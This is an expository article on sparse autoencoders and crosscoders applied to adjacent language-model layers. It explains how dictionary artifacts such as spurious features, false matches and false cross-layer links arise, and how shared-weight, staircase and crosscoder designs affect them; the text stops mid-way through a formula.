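# Sparse autoencoders trained on adjacent layers and the dictionary artifacts they produce

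## Sparse autoencoders, adjacent layers and what counts as an artifact

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions, picked from a long learned list called a dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings, use the dictionary to identify what the network represents. If one direction is active on text about bridges and inactive elsewhere, they take it as a sign that the network represents bridges. A standard sparse autoencoder covers one layer, so following a computation through several layers requires several dictionaries, or one that spans them. Some of the directions found this way, and some of the apparent connections between layers, are artifacts, meaning that they come from training the dictionaries and have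 no counterpart in the network. Artifacts are hard to identify in adjacent layers because the network's activity in those layers is already so similar.

### The residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update it layer by layer. The list at any one point is called an activation vector, and in Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 numbers. The list as it is updated from the first layer to the last is called the residual stream.

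Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a layer as two additions. An attention sublayer reads the stream and brings in information from other token positions. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position by itself. Both add their output to the stream:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention(l) + MLP(l)

Here h(l) is the stream as it enters layer l, and h(0) is the embedding, the vector the model looks up for the token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) unroll the equation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, to show that the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. A layer cannot overwrite the stream, so it can remove something only by adding its negative.

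Neighbouring activations resemble each other largely because each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the stream and 30% as long, the cosine similarity between the activations before and after that layer is still 0.96. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found very high values between all neighbouring layers, often close to 1. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports values above 95% across a run of late layers and classes those layers as idle.

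High cosines overstate how similar adjacent layers' activations are, though. Csordás and colleagues attribute them to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's activation vectors to cluster around a few shared directions, so that even vectors for unrelated tokens look similar. What each layer adds to the residual stream shows a different pattern. Through much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, the additions point against the stream, which suggests erasure, and from the middle onwards they point along it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares the additions of consecutive layers and finds an average cosine of about −0.2 in five of the seven model families tested. So two neighbouring activations can be nearly identical overall even when the small difference between them reflects meaningful computation that partly opposes the previous layer's.

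Researchers also use "adjacent" more loosely. They often train dictionaries at only some layers, such as every fourth one. Adjacent layers are then consecutive layers in that subset, with several updates between them.

### From an activation to a dictionary

Take an activation vector x from one point in the stream. A sparse autoencoder with M dictionary features gives each feature j an encoder vector e(j), a bias b(j) and a decoder direction d(j). The encoder computes a score for every feature, a sparsity rule turns most of the scores into zeros, and the decoder adds up the directions of whatever is left:

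a(j) = e(j)·x + b(j)

z(j) = rule applied to a(j)

x̂ = c + z(1)d(1) + … + z(M)d(M)

The number z(j) is the feature's activation on that token, x̂ is the reconstruction, and c is a constant offset. M is larger than the number of dimensions, sometimes vastly so. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In its classic form, the training loss combines the squared reconstruction error with a penalty on the activations:

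loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z(1) + … + z(M))

The penalty is the L1 term, and λ sets its weight. Other designs drop or change the penalty and limit the number of active features more directly. Four rules account for most dictionaries in use, and Barez and colleagues give them in essentially this form:

| Rule | Activation of feature j | How it produces sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | z(j) = max(0, a(j)) | The L1 term in the loss pushes activations towards zero, and also shrinks those that stay on. |
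| TopK | z(j) = a(j) if it is among the k largest scores on the token, otherwise 0 | Every token gets at most k active features. |
| BatchTopK | z(j) = a(j) if it is among the B·k largest scores in a batch of B tokens, otherwise 0 | The budget holds on average, so a complicated token can use more than k features. |
| JumpReLU | z(j) = a(j) if a(j) > τ(j), otherwise 0 | Each feature learns its own threshold τ(j). |

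Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction lowers an L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Most designs prevent this by fixing the decoder directions at length 1, while Templeton and colleagues multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. A feature's encoder vector and decoder direction also need not agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an early demonstration of the method, forced them to be identical, partly to remove any doubt about which of the two "is" the feature. That doubt returns in designs that train them separately, since a feature may then detect one direction and write another.

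A sparse autoencoder's loss has no term for any other layer. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) makes the more general point that the objective rewards a sparse reconstruction of x without accounting for the computations that produced x or will use it. When two dictionaries are trained separately at layers l and l+1, the loss therefore doesn't reward agreement between them, however similar their training data.

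Three numbers describe a trained dictionary. L0 is the average number of features active on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained is the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations:

FVU = mean ‖x − x̂‖² / mean ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Zero means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is what one gets by guessing the average every time. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries had an L0 below 300 and an FVU of at most 0.35. The third number is the cosine similarity between decoder directions, which serves to match features across dictionaries. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, count a feature as shared between two dictionaries if its best match has a cosine of at least 0.7.

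FVU weights each direction by its variance, so one direction with very high variance can dominate it. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries that explained 99.96% of the total variance but did not explain 33% of the variance outside a single dominant direction.

### The hope behind the method

Two hypotheses motivate sparse autoencoders. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that the activation extends further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. The superposition hypothesis adds that the network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, because measuring the activation along one concept's direction also picks up a little of the concepts that overlap with it. The interference stays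 tolerable if only a few concepts are present at a time.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Here max(0, h) recovers the first feature and max(0, −h) the second, unless both are present, in which case they cancel and h is 0, just as when neither is present. If each feature appears independently on one token in a hundred, both appear together on one in ten thousand. A linear readout, by contrast, can never recover more than half the variance of either feature. Three features can similarly share a plane by pointing at 120° to one another. Projecting the activation onto each direction and setting negative values to zero exactly recovers any feature that appears alone, but all three at equal strength sum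 to zero.

A space with more dimensions can fit more directions with little overlap between them. The Welch bound gives a lower limit on the largest overlap among a given number of directions. For 3,072 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2, a small older language model, that limit is a cosine of about 0.03.

If a network stores its features like this, a sparse dictionary seems like the right tool for extracting them. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that each activation is a sparse combination of unknown "network features", and they want a dictionary in which every network feature has a close counterpart among the "dictionary features". Here, *model feature* means a variable that the network itself represents and uses, and *dictionary feature* means one unit of a trained sparse autoencoder. The two terms should be kept strictly separate because any match between them has to be demonstrated.

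Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues note that dictionary learning can return interpretable features even without superposition, and that some representations seem not to be linear directions. Finding interpretable features is therefore weak evidence of superposition.

### Why good reconstruction settles so little

A dictionary can have few active features and almost no error without having found the model features, as a small example shows. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) discusses a general feature, "blue", alongside specialised ones such as "blue circle", and this case fits in two dimensions.

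Suppose the network represents "blue" as the unit vector u = (1, 0) and "circle" as the unit vector v = (0, 1). The data contain three kinds of token in equal numbers: blue things, circles, and blue circles. Their activations are u, v and u + v. A dictionary with decoder directions u and v reconstructs all three exactly. One feature is active on each of the first two kinds of token and two are active on the third, so the dictionary's L0 is 1.33.

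We can now add a third direction, the composite w = (u + v)/√2, which also has length 1. The blue circle then needs only one feature, since w with activation √2 gives u + v exactly. The error is still zero, L0 drops to 1, and the average L1 penalty per token falls from 1.33 to 1.14. An ordinary encoder can implement this by giving the "blue" feature the encoder vector (1, −1), so that the presence of a circle switches it off. The dictionary with the invented feature therefore does better on the training objective, but its "blue" feature stays inactive on blue circles, which is a small instance of the failure known as absorption.

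The activations also cannot establish that w is wrong. Another network could represent "blue circle" as a variable in its own right, stored along w, and have the same three activation vectors. The two networks would differ in whether later layers use u and v independently or respond to the combination, and the loss does not measure that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, observes that the reconstruction term keeps the encoder from inventing labels that do not preserve the activation. This does not rule out "blue circle", which preserves the activation perfectly.

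This problem is called non-identifiability, meaning that many dictionaries, with different activations, give the same reconstruction. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a condition that partly rules this out, based on the spark of a dictionary. The spark is the smallest number of the dictionary's directions that are linearly dependent. If it exceeds 2k, no activation has two different codes with k or fewer active features. The directions u, v and w are linearly dependent but any two of them are independent, so the spark is 3. That guarantees a unique code with one active feature but not with two, so it doesn't rule out a second code for u + v. The guarantee is unlikely to apply to real dictionaries anyway, because the version for TopK autoencoders assumes zero reconstruction error, and the dictionaries above are far from that.

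A weaker demand is that training the dictionary twice should give the same result. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines identifiability this way, up to the order and sign of the features, and treats it as a precondition for recovering any ground truth. Trained dictionaries often fail this test because their features depend on the random seed. Passing it would not rule out artifacts, since the composite w lowers the loss and a second run from another random start is likely to learn it again. Barez and colleagues therefore advise researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximate decomposition and not as the true features.

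### What counts as an artifact

An artifact is a dictionary feature, match or link that results from the dictionary's training setup and has no counterpart in the network. Whether people can interpret a feature doesn't determine whether it is an artifact. A "blue circle" feature is easy to understand, but it would be an artifact in a network that only uses "blue" and "circle" as separate variables. A feature that people find baffling may track a variable that the network uses but nobody has a word for.

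One objection to the definition is that it seems to presuppose a definite list of model features to check against. Nobody has such a list, and a complete list of directions may not exist if the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is false. The definition can still be used because most claims about a dictionary are narrower. Shi and colleagues grade these claims by strength. A modest claim is that some decoder can read a feature's value from the activations. Claiming to have identified the feature's direction is stronger, as is claiming that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the supposed pathway. None of these claims guarantees the others, and an artifact can undermine any of them. Between adjacent layers, this happens in three ways.

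A spurious feature is a dictionary feature that the model does not use. The composite w is spurious if later layers use u and v separately. This is a failure to identify the model's features, and it can occur with a single dictionary at a single layer.

False matches and mismatches arise when two dictionaries are compared. Suppose that layer l adds nothing for these tokens, so h(l+1) = h(l), and that the dictionary at l has learned u and v while the dictionary at l+1 has learned u, v and w. The cosine between w and either u or v is 0.707. At a threshold of 0.7, w counts as a continuation of "blue" (or, equally, of "circle"), although it is active on different tokens. At a threshold of 0.8, w has no match and looks like a feature that the network creates at layer l+1. Both conclusions are wrong, because the two dictionaries describe the same activations.

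The same pair of dictionaries can produce a false causal link, in which dictionary features at two layers appear connected by a computation that the network does not perform. The stream carries u ("blue") and v ("circle") forward from layer l to layer l+1, and the encoder of the second dictionary combines them into w ("blue circle"). A diagram of the two layers would show "blue" and "circle" feeding into "blue circle", as if the network computed a logical AND between the layers. A naive intervention appears to confirm this, because removing u at layer l switches off w at layer l+1. However, the link describes how one dictionary translates into the other. Finding out whether the network uses the conjunction requires looking at what changes later in the network itself.

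In that example, separate training creates false differences between layers, because each dictionary resolves ambiguous cases independently, and any mismatch then looks like the work of the layer in between. The obvious remedy is to train the dictionaries together, for instance as a crosscoder, which uses one set of feature activations to reconstruct several layers at once. But joint training can cause the opposite error. Suppose that layer l really erases v and writes a new direction t in its place, on exactly the same tokens. Separate features for v and t require two activations, while one shared feature that writes v at layer l and t at layer l+1 requires only one and reconstructs both layers exactly. The sparsity rule therefore favours the shared feature, and anyone who looks only at its activations sees a single feature persisting across the two layers, even though v was replaced by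 t.

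## Training separate or weight-sharing dictionaries for neighbouring layers

Researchers can train dictionaries for neighbouring layers separately, with some shared weights, or as a single dictionary for all the layers. More sharing removes some of the chance differences between layers, but it also builds in agreement that would otherwise be evidence about the network. Most of these methods date from 2024, and their developers tested them on small models, mainly from Pythia, a family of open language models for research.

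### One dictionary per layer

The simplest procedure is to run the network on a large body of text, record the residual stream after each layer, and train a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer's activations from its own random start. This saves no computation and serves as the baseline for the other procedures. Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024), in *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, calculate that a dictionary for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B with 32 features per dimension has about 1.07 billion parameters. Dictionaries for all 32 layers would have about 34 billion, more than four times as many as the model.

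To see how far such dictionaries apply beyond their own layer, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, trained one for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M and tried every dictionary on every layer. They replaced the activation with its reconstruction, let the network run on, and measured its loss, the average error of its next-token predictions. Their score sets this loss between two reference points:

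score = (loss with activation set to zero − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activation set to zero − loss of intact network)

A score of 1 means the replacement does not hurt the model's performance, and 0 means it is no better than deleting the activation. The dictionaries worked partly on adjacent layers, and better on the layer before their own than on the layer after. This may be because the residual stream accumulates the outputs of successive layers. A dictionary for a later layer has to cover much of what earlier layers added, whereas a dictionary for an earlier layer has no directions for what later layers add.

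Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, ran a similar test on three Pythia models and found that each dictionary did best on its own layer. In Pythia-410M, the error changed sharply between the dictionaries for layers 4 and 5. The network may reorganise its representations there, or the two training runs may have converged on different solutions. With only one dictionary per layer, we can't tell these explanations apart.

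The same ambiguity affects individual features. A variable that persists through several layers may have its own dictionary feature at one layer, none at the next, and several narrower ones after that. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) points out that such inconsistencies add feature connections that come from training the dictionaries rather than from the network.

### Starting from a neighbour's weights

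Another procedure uses less compute by training dictionaries from scratch for only every other layer. For each layer in between, the researcher copies a neighbouring layer's trained dictionary and continues training it on the new layer's activations. The copy comes from the preceding layer in forward transfer and from the following layer in backward transfer. Ghilardi and colleagues trained each from-scratch dictionary on one billion tokens and fine-tuned the copies on 100 to 500 million tokens at a third of the original learning rate.

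For 12 layers, training everything from scratch takes 12 billion tokens. Six dictionaries from scratch and six copies fine-tuned on 100 million tokens take 6.6 billion, a saving of 45%. With 500 million tokens per copy the saving is 25%. (The paper also gives reductions of 42% for forward and 46% for backward transfer, which don't quite fit this calculation.)

The fine-tuned copies did well on reconstruction. The rescaled reconstruction score is 0 for the neighbour's dictionary left unchanged and 1 for a dictionary trained from scratch on the layer in question. After 500 million tokens, forward transfer scored between 0.88 and 1.01 at every layer but one, and backward transfer between 0.81 and 1.10 at every layer but one. The exceptions, at 0.49 and 0.43, come from a pair of adjacent layers where the unchanged neighbour already did almost as well as a dictionary trained from scratch, which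 left little room for improvement.

On three language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, the copies' most important features preserved the network's performance at least as well as those of the baseline dictionaries. Human annotators also found about as many interpretable features in the copies as in the baselines.

It is much harder to infer continuity between layers from such dictionaries. A copied dictionary keeps its feature numbering, so feature 949 at layer 8 can be compared directly with feature 949 at layers 7 and 9. All three respond to similar text. Ghilardi and colleagues found many such pairs, particularly among the most interpretable features. They call this "feature transfer" and warn that it may keep a fine-tuned dictionary from learning features specific to its own layer.

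This can mislead, as the earlier example of blue circles shows. Suppose the dictionary at layer l has learned the composite "blue circle", although the network only uses "blue" and "circle" separately. The copy at layer l+1 starts with the composite, and fine-tuning keeps it because the composite lowers the loss there too. The artifact then appears at the same index in both layers and looks like a variable the network carries forward.

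Each copy can be checked against a dictionary trained from scratch on the same layer. For every feature in one dictionary, the researchers took the highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other, then averaged the results. This average, the mean maximum cosine similarity, fell in deeper layers and dropped sharply when they transferred a dictionary from the last layer to the one before it. But two dictionaries trained from scratch on the same layer also differ, so copying may not explain the whole gap. Training a second dictionary from scratch at each layer would show how much of the gap arises without copying.

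### One dictionary for a group of layers

Instead of copying a dictionary, researchers can train one on several contiguous layers. Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari chose the groups by angular distance, which is the angle between two activation vectors for the same token divided by 180°:

distance(x, y) = arccos(cosine similarity of x and y) / π

Vectors that point the same way have distance 0 and perpendicular vectors 0.5. A layer that adds a perpendicular vector 30% as long as the stream moves it by about 0.09. The procedure has four steps:

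1. Average the angular distance between every pair of layers over five million tokens.
2. Start with each layer as its own group, leaving out the last layer, which is far from all the others.
3. Merge the two groups whose most distant pair of layers is closest, and repeat until the chosen number of groups remains.
4. Train one dictionary per group on the activations of all its layers.

With five groups, the method grouped Pythia-160M's layers as 1–3, 4–5, 6–7, 8–9 and 10–11. It gave no clear way to choose the number of groups, so *Group-SAE* (2025), by Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, introduced the average maximum angular distance. This is the largest angular distance between layers in each group, averaged over the groups. It generally falls as the number of groups rises, so it can guide the trade-off between training fewer dictionaries and grouping more similar layers.

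Anisotropy inflates the cosine similarity between layers, so it also makes them look closer by angular distance. Subtracting each layer's average activation first, as Lawson and colleagues did before computing cosine similarities, reduces this effect.

Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari give the speedup as (L − 1)/k for L layers and k groups, which is 2.2 for five groups in a 12-layer model. This ratio compares the number of dictionaries trained, not the computation used to train them. If every token supplies an activation from every layer in the group, a dictionary for three layers processes three times as many activations as a dictionary for one. Computation falls by the stated factor only if each shared dictionary trains on about as many activations in total as a single-layer dictionary would.

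Reconstruction was only slightly worse, even with one dictionary for all 11 layers. On the three language tasks, the shared dictionaries matched the baseline or slightly exceeded it. *Group-SAE* also reports a minimal effect on reconstruction across several Pythia models. Features were less interpretable when all the layers were in one group, because more of them responded to several unrelated things.

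Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari conclude that adjacent layers share a common set of underlying features. Good reconstruction is weak evidence for this, because a shared dictionary could reconstruct two layers equally well with half its features reserved for each. To find out whether that is happening, we need to check which layers each feature is active in.

Sharing weights also hides changes in a variable's direction between layers, because each feature has one encoder vector and one decoder direction for the whole group. The dictionary has to represent such a variable either with two features, which makes it look like two variables, or with one compromise direction that fits neither layer well.

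### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained a multi-layer sparse autoencoder, which shares one dictionary across all layers, and measured the layers at which its features are active. They recorded the residual stream after every layer and treated each activation as a separate training example, so one token in a 12-layer model gives 12 examples. The dictionary encodes each example without information about its layer. In their main experiments, it had 64 features per dimension of the residual stream, with at most 32 active on any one example.

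Training one multi-layer dictionary takes about as much computation as training a single-layer dictionary for every layer on the same tokens, but it leaves only one set of features to store and interpret. The table gives the multi-layer dictionary's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the increase in the network's loss when a reconstruction replaces the activation.

| Model | FVU | Increase in loss |
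|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.565 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.432 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.414 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.095 | 0.404 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.106 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.093 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.210 | 1.483 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.299 | 0.347 |

On the three smallest Pythia models, Lawson and colleagues also trained single-layer dictionaries with the same settings. The multi-layer dictionary did about as well as each single-layer dictionary did on its own layer, and it performed more evenly across layers. FVU was a poor guide to the damage done to the network. It was lower for Gemma than for Llama, but Gemma's loss increased about four times as much.

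Because the residual stream carries information forward, the researchers expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they turned each feature's activations on a token into a distribution over layers, where the share of layer l is the feature's activation there divided by the sum of its activations at all layers. The variance of this distribution is zero if the feature is active at only one layer.

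Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 7, equally strongly, on another. The variance in layer is 0 on each token, but over the two tokens together the mean layer is 5 and the variance is 4. A feature can therefore be active at several layers across tokens without persisting from one layer to the next on any single token.

Over ten million tokens, the variance within individual features was 54–88% of the total variance, so a typical feature was active at a wide range of layers. On a single token, however, a feature's variance was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens, and most features were active at just one layer.

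Lawson and colleagues attribute this to representation drift, a change from layer to layer in how the network represents information. The sparsity rule may also contribute, because it keeps only the 32 highest-scoring features active. A feature that ranks 32nd at one layer and 33rd at the next becomes inactive even if its score is unchanged.

Alternatively, the dictionary may have learned a separate copy of the same feature for each layer. The researchers counted pairs of features with similar decoder directions and compared the count with those for two artificial dictionaries, one of random vectors and one of noisy copies. The trained dictionary had only slightly more such pairs than the random one. This is evidence against near-identical copies but doesn't rule out copies whose directions differ substantially.

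The researchers also tested whether each layer stores the same information in a different coordinate system. They applied the tuned lens before encoding and reversed it after decoding. The tuned lens is a set of learned transformations, one per layer, that map the stream into roughly the coordinates of the final layer. If coordinates were the main obstacle, features should have become active at more layers.

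That did not clearly happen. The within-feature share of the variance over all tokens fell to 37–41%, while the single-token share rose somewhat, and Lawson and colleagues call the findings qualitatively similar. The tuned lens is trained to predict the network's output rather than to align its features, so this result rules out only the differences in coordinates that such a transformation can correct.

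A feature that is active at two layers of a multi-layer dictionary is the same feature by construction, because the same encoder vector detected it at both, but the network may use that direction differently at each layer. If one feature becomes inactive at a later layer and another becomes active, the network may have moved the same variable to a new direction. Lawson and colleagues first tried giving all layers a single set of activations, as crosscoders do, but dropped this approach because it could not show how a feature's activation changes from layer to layer.

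### Staircase dictionaries

Staircase SAEs, which Fillingham and colleagues introduced in 2025, share weights across layers but add new features at each layer. All the layers use one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix, both divided into blocks of n features, and layer i uses the first i blocks. With blocks of 512 features, the dictionary has 512 features at the first point in the stream, 1,024 at the second and 2,560 at the fifth.

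Each layer has its own encoder and decoder biases. The decoder bias centres the reconstruction on that layer's activations. The encoder biases raise or lower each feature's score, so training can switch off an unhelpful feature at one layer by giving it a very negative bias, without affecting other layers. Switching off all the earlier blocks this way would turn the staircase back into a set of independent dictionaries of width n. The extra biases add only about 1.5% to the number of parameters, but the method uses more computation, since five points in the stream use 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 blocks instead of 5.

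Most of the experiments used a toy transformer with four layers and 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. For its number of parameters, the staircase increased the network's loss less than either independent dictionaries or a single dictionary fully shared across all layers. On GPT-2 small, human evaluators had no clear preference between the staircase's features and those of standard dictionaries. The staircase also scored better on a measure of how sparse the connections between layers were, once that measure accounted for the larger number of possible connections.

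At each layer, about 55–75% of the active features came from earlier blocks and 25–45% from the layer's own block. These figures don't by themselves show that most of what a layer represents is carried over from previous layers, because earlier blocks also contain most of the available features. If active features were drawn evenly from all those available, earlier blocks would supply 50% of them at the second point in the stream, 67% at the third, 75% at the fourth and 80% at the fifth. The reported reuse is within that range, and Fillingham and colleagues note that layers tend to activate features from their own blocks preferentially.

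Every layer that uses a block helps to train it, so "reused from earlier layers" is also a loose description. The first block learns from the activations of all the layers, and some of its features may be useful mainly at the end of the network.

The researchers also tried a variant in which each layer could use earlier layers' blocks but trained only its own. The layers hardly used the earlier blocks, and the variant did worse than both the normal staircase and independent dictionaries. In this toy model, features fitted only to earlier layers were rarely competitive with features fitted to the current one. Much of the reuse in the normal staircase therefore seems to depend on training the shared blocks for several layers at once.

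### Settings to hold equal

A researcher who uses published dictionaries also inherits their settings. Lawson and colleagues released their multi-layer dictionaries, each of which covers every layer of its model. Gemma Scope, a 2024 collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, contains dictionaries that each cover a single layer. A fair comparison between consecutive layers requires dictionaries with matching settings, because any setting that differs can produce a difference that appears to come from the network.

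Both dictionaries should be trained on the same tokens, with the same exclusions. A dictionary can't learn a feature for something absent from its training text, and one that trains for longer may separate features that the other still combines. Even with equal amounts of text, one dictionary may be less fully trained than the other. Lawson and colleagues continued training on Gemma 2 2B to about 2.5 billion tokens, compared with one billion for other models, because results for that model were improving more slowly.

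A wider dictionary can give separate features to cases that a narrower one covers with a single feature. If the dictionary at layer l+1 is wider, the network may therefore appear to make finer distinctions there. Staircase dictionaries have this problem by design, since every layer has more features available than the one before.

L0 is the average number of features the dictionary uses to describe an activation. A dictionary limited to one active feature needs a composite feature to represent a blue circle, but one allowed two can combine "blue" and "circle". With TopK, a researcher can set the same limit for both layers directly. With an L1 penalty, the researcher has to adjust the weight λ at each layer until the L0 values match, because the same λ affects activations of different lengths differently.

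Lawson and colleagues found that activations get longer through the network, so using the same λ at each layer doesn't produce the same sparsity. If activations at layer l+1 are twice as long as those at layer l, the squared error is four times as large but the L1 penalty only doubles. The penalty is then half as large relative to the error, so the dictionary at the later layer tends to use more features.

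Normalising the activations removes this difference in scale. This matters even more when layers share a dictionary, because otherwise the layer with the largest activation norms dominates the squared error and the shared features fit that layer best. Lawson and colleagues avoided this by standardising the activations and using FVU as the reconstruction error. Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari used unnormalised activations and plain squared error for their layer groups, so the later layers in each group probably had more influence on the shared features.

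Initialisation is the hardest setting to control. Different random starts can lead to different features even when the two layers are identical. Starting one dictionary from the other's trained weights reduces those differences, but some features may then remain only because they were copied. Starting both dictionaries from the same random weights is a reasonable compromise. Repeating the training at each layer from several other random starts gives a baseline, since a difference between layers is informative only if it exceeds the difference between two runs on the same layer.

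## Training one set of features or one objective across several layers

Even when two dictionaries have matching settings, a researcher has to work out which of their features correspond. A crosscoder removes that step by giving several layers a single set of feature activations. Other methods keep one dictionary per layer but link their training. Jacobian sparse autoencoders penalise the connections between two dictionaries, while residualised sparse autoencoders train the later dictionary only on what the earlier layer's activations fail to predict.

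### One activation for several layers

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) for two reasons. First, a network may build one variable in several layers at once, with each layer supplying part of it, which they call cross-layer superposition. Second, separate dictionaries need a new feature at every layer for a variable that stays in the residual stream. In their example, two variables are present at five consecutive layers and combine into a third, which is present at the last three. An ideal crosscoder needs three features to represent them, while separate dictionaries need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13, with many links that only record a variable persisting from one layer to the next.

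A crosscoder over L layers gives feature j an encoder vector e(l,j) and a decoder direction d(l,j) for each layer l, but only one bias and one activation:

a(j) = b(j) + e(1,j)·h(1) + … + e(L,j)·h(L)

z(j) = max(0, a(j))

ĥ(l) = c(l) + z(1)d(l,1) + … + z(M)d(l,M)

The encoder adds up the evidence for a feature from all the layers, and the decoder uses the same activation z(j) to reconstruct each layer. With only one layer, this is an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

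A crosscoder identifies a feature by the set of tokens on which it is active and lets the feature's direction differ from layer to layer, whereas the multi-layer sparse autoencoder of Lawson and colleagues identifies a feature by its encoder vector. A single crosscoder feature can therefore track a variable even when the network represents it in different directions at different layers.

Crosscoder feature j contributes a vector of length z(j)·‖d(l,j)‖ at layer l, so the ratio of its contribution lengths at two layers is the same on every token where the feature is active. If a variable enters the stream at layer 3 on some tokens and at layer 7 on others, a single crosscoder feature cannot represent the difference.

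### How the penalty treats shared features

The crosscoder's loss adds the squared errors of all the layers to a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖h(1) − ĥ(1)‖² + … + ‖h(L) − ĥ(L)‖² + λ·(z(1)N(1) + … + z(M)N(M))

N(j) = ‖d(1,j)‖ + … + ‖d(L,j)‖

N(j) is the sum of the norms (lengths) of the feature's decoder directions at the different layers. It could instead be the length of the single vector formed by concatenating these directions, √(‖d(1,j)‖² + … + ‖d(L,j)‖²). The choice affects which features the crosscoder learns. The table shows the penalty for two layers, with every activation equal to 1 and λ left out.

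| Features in use | Sum of norms | Norm of the concatenated decoder |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, length 1 at one layer | 1 | 1 |
| One feature, length 1 at one layer and 0.1 at the other | 1.1 | 1.005 |
| One feature, length 1 at both layers | 2 | 1.41 |
| Two features, each of length 1 at a different layer | 2 | 2 |

Suppose again that a layer erases v and writes t in its place on the same tokens. Merging v and t into one feature lowers the penalty by 29% with the concatenated norm. With the sum, merging leaves the penalty unchanged but frees a dictionary feature for something else. A TopK crosscoder has no such penalty, but merging still frees one of the k features it can activate on each of those tokens.

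The second row matters for features that belong to one layer. Keeping a small, unneeded direction at the other layer adds 0.1 to the sum but only 0.005 to the concatenated norm, so penalizing the sum pushes unneeded directions towards zero much harder. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used crosscoders to compare two language models. They report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the sum encourages features exclusive to one model and that the concatenated norm does not produce them. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation vectors, including pairs from layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. They counted a feature as exclusive if more than 90% of its summed decoder norm belonged to one member of the pair, and found no exclusive features with either the concatenated norm or TopK. The absence of layer-specific features in either kind of crosscoder is therefore poor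 evidence that the layers share all their features. However, the sum can produce false layer-specific features.

Lindsey and colleagues used the sum throughout. The sum also makes a crosscoder's loss comparable with the total loss of separate dictionaries, because spreading a feature over several layers does not lower its penalty. They note that the concatenated norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active features, and may suit researchers who need neither the comparison nor layer-specific features.

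### Causal and acausal versions

The crosscoder described so far is acausal, because every feature reads from all the layers it reconstructs. Information computed only at layer 10 can therefore help activate a feature that is used to reconstruct layer 2. Barez and colleagues recommend this version for studying relationships between features after the fact. To describe a computation in the order the network performs it, researchers have to restrict which layers each feature reads from and writes to.

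| Version | A feature reads | A feature helps reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | The residual stream at every layer | The residual stream at every layer |
| Weakly causal | The residual stream at one layer | The residual stream at that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal, or cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

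An ordinary transcoder reads the input of one MLP and predicts that MLP's output. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts the outputs of later MLPs. Each feature that reads at layer l has a separate decoder direction for each MLP output from layer l onwards, and the prediction for an MLP sums the contributions of all features that read at or before its layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so its cross-layer transcoder needs 17·18/2 = 153 decoder matrices, compared with 17 for a set of ordinary transcoders.

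The sparsity penalty for a feature with activation z is

λ·tanh(C·‖D‖·z)

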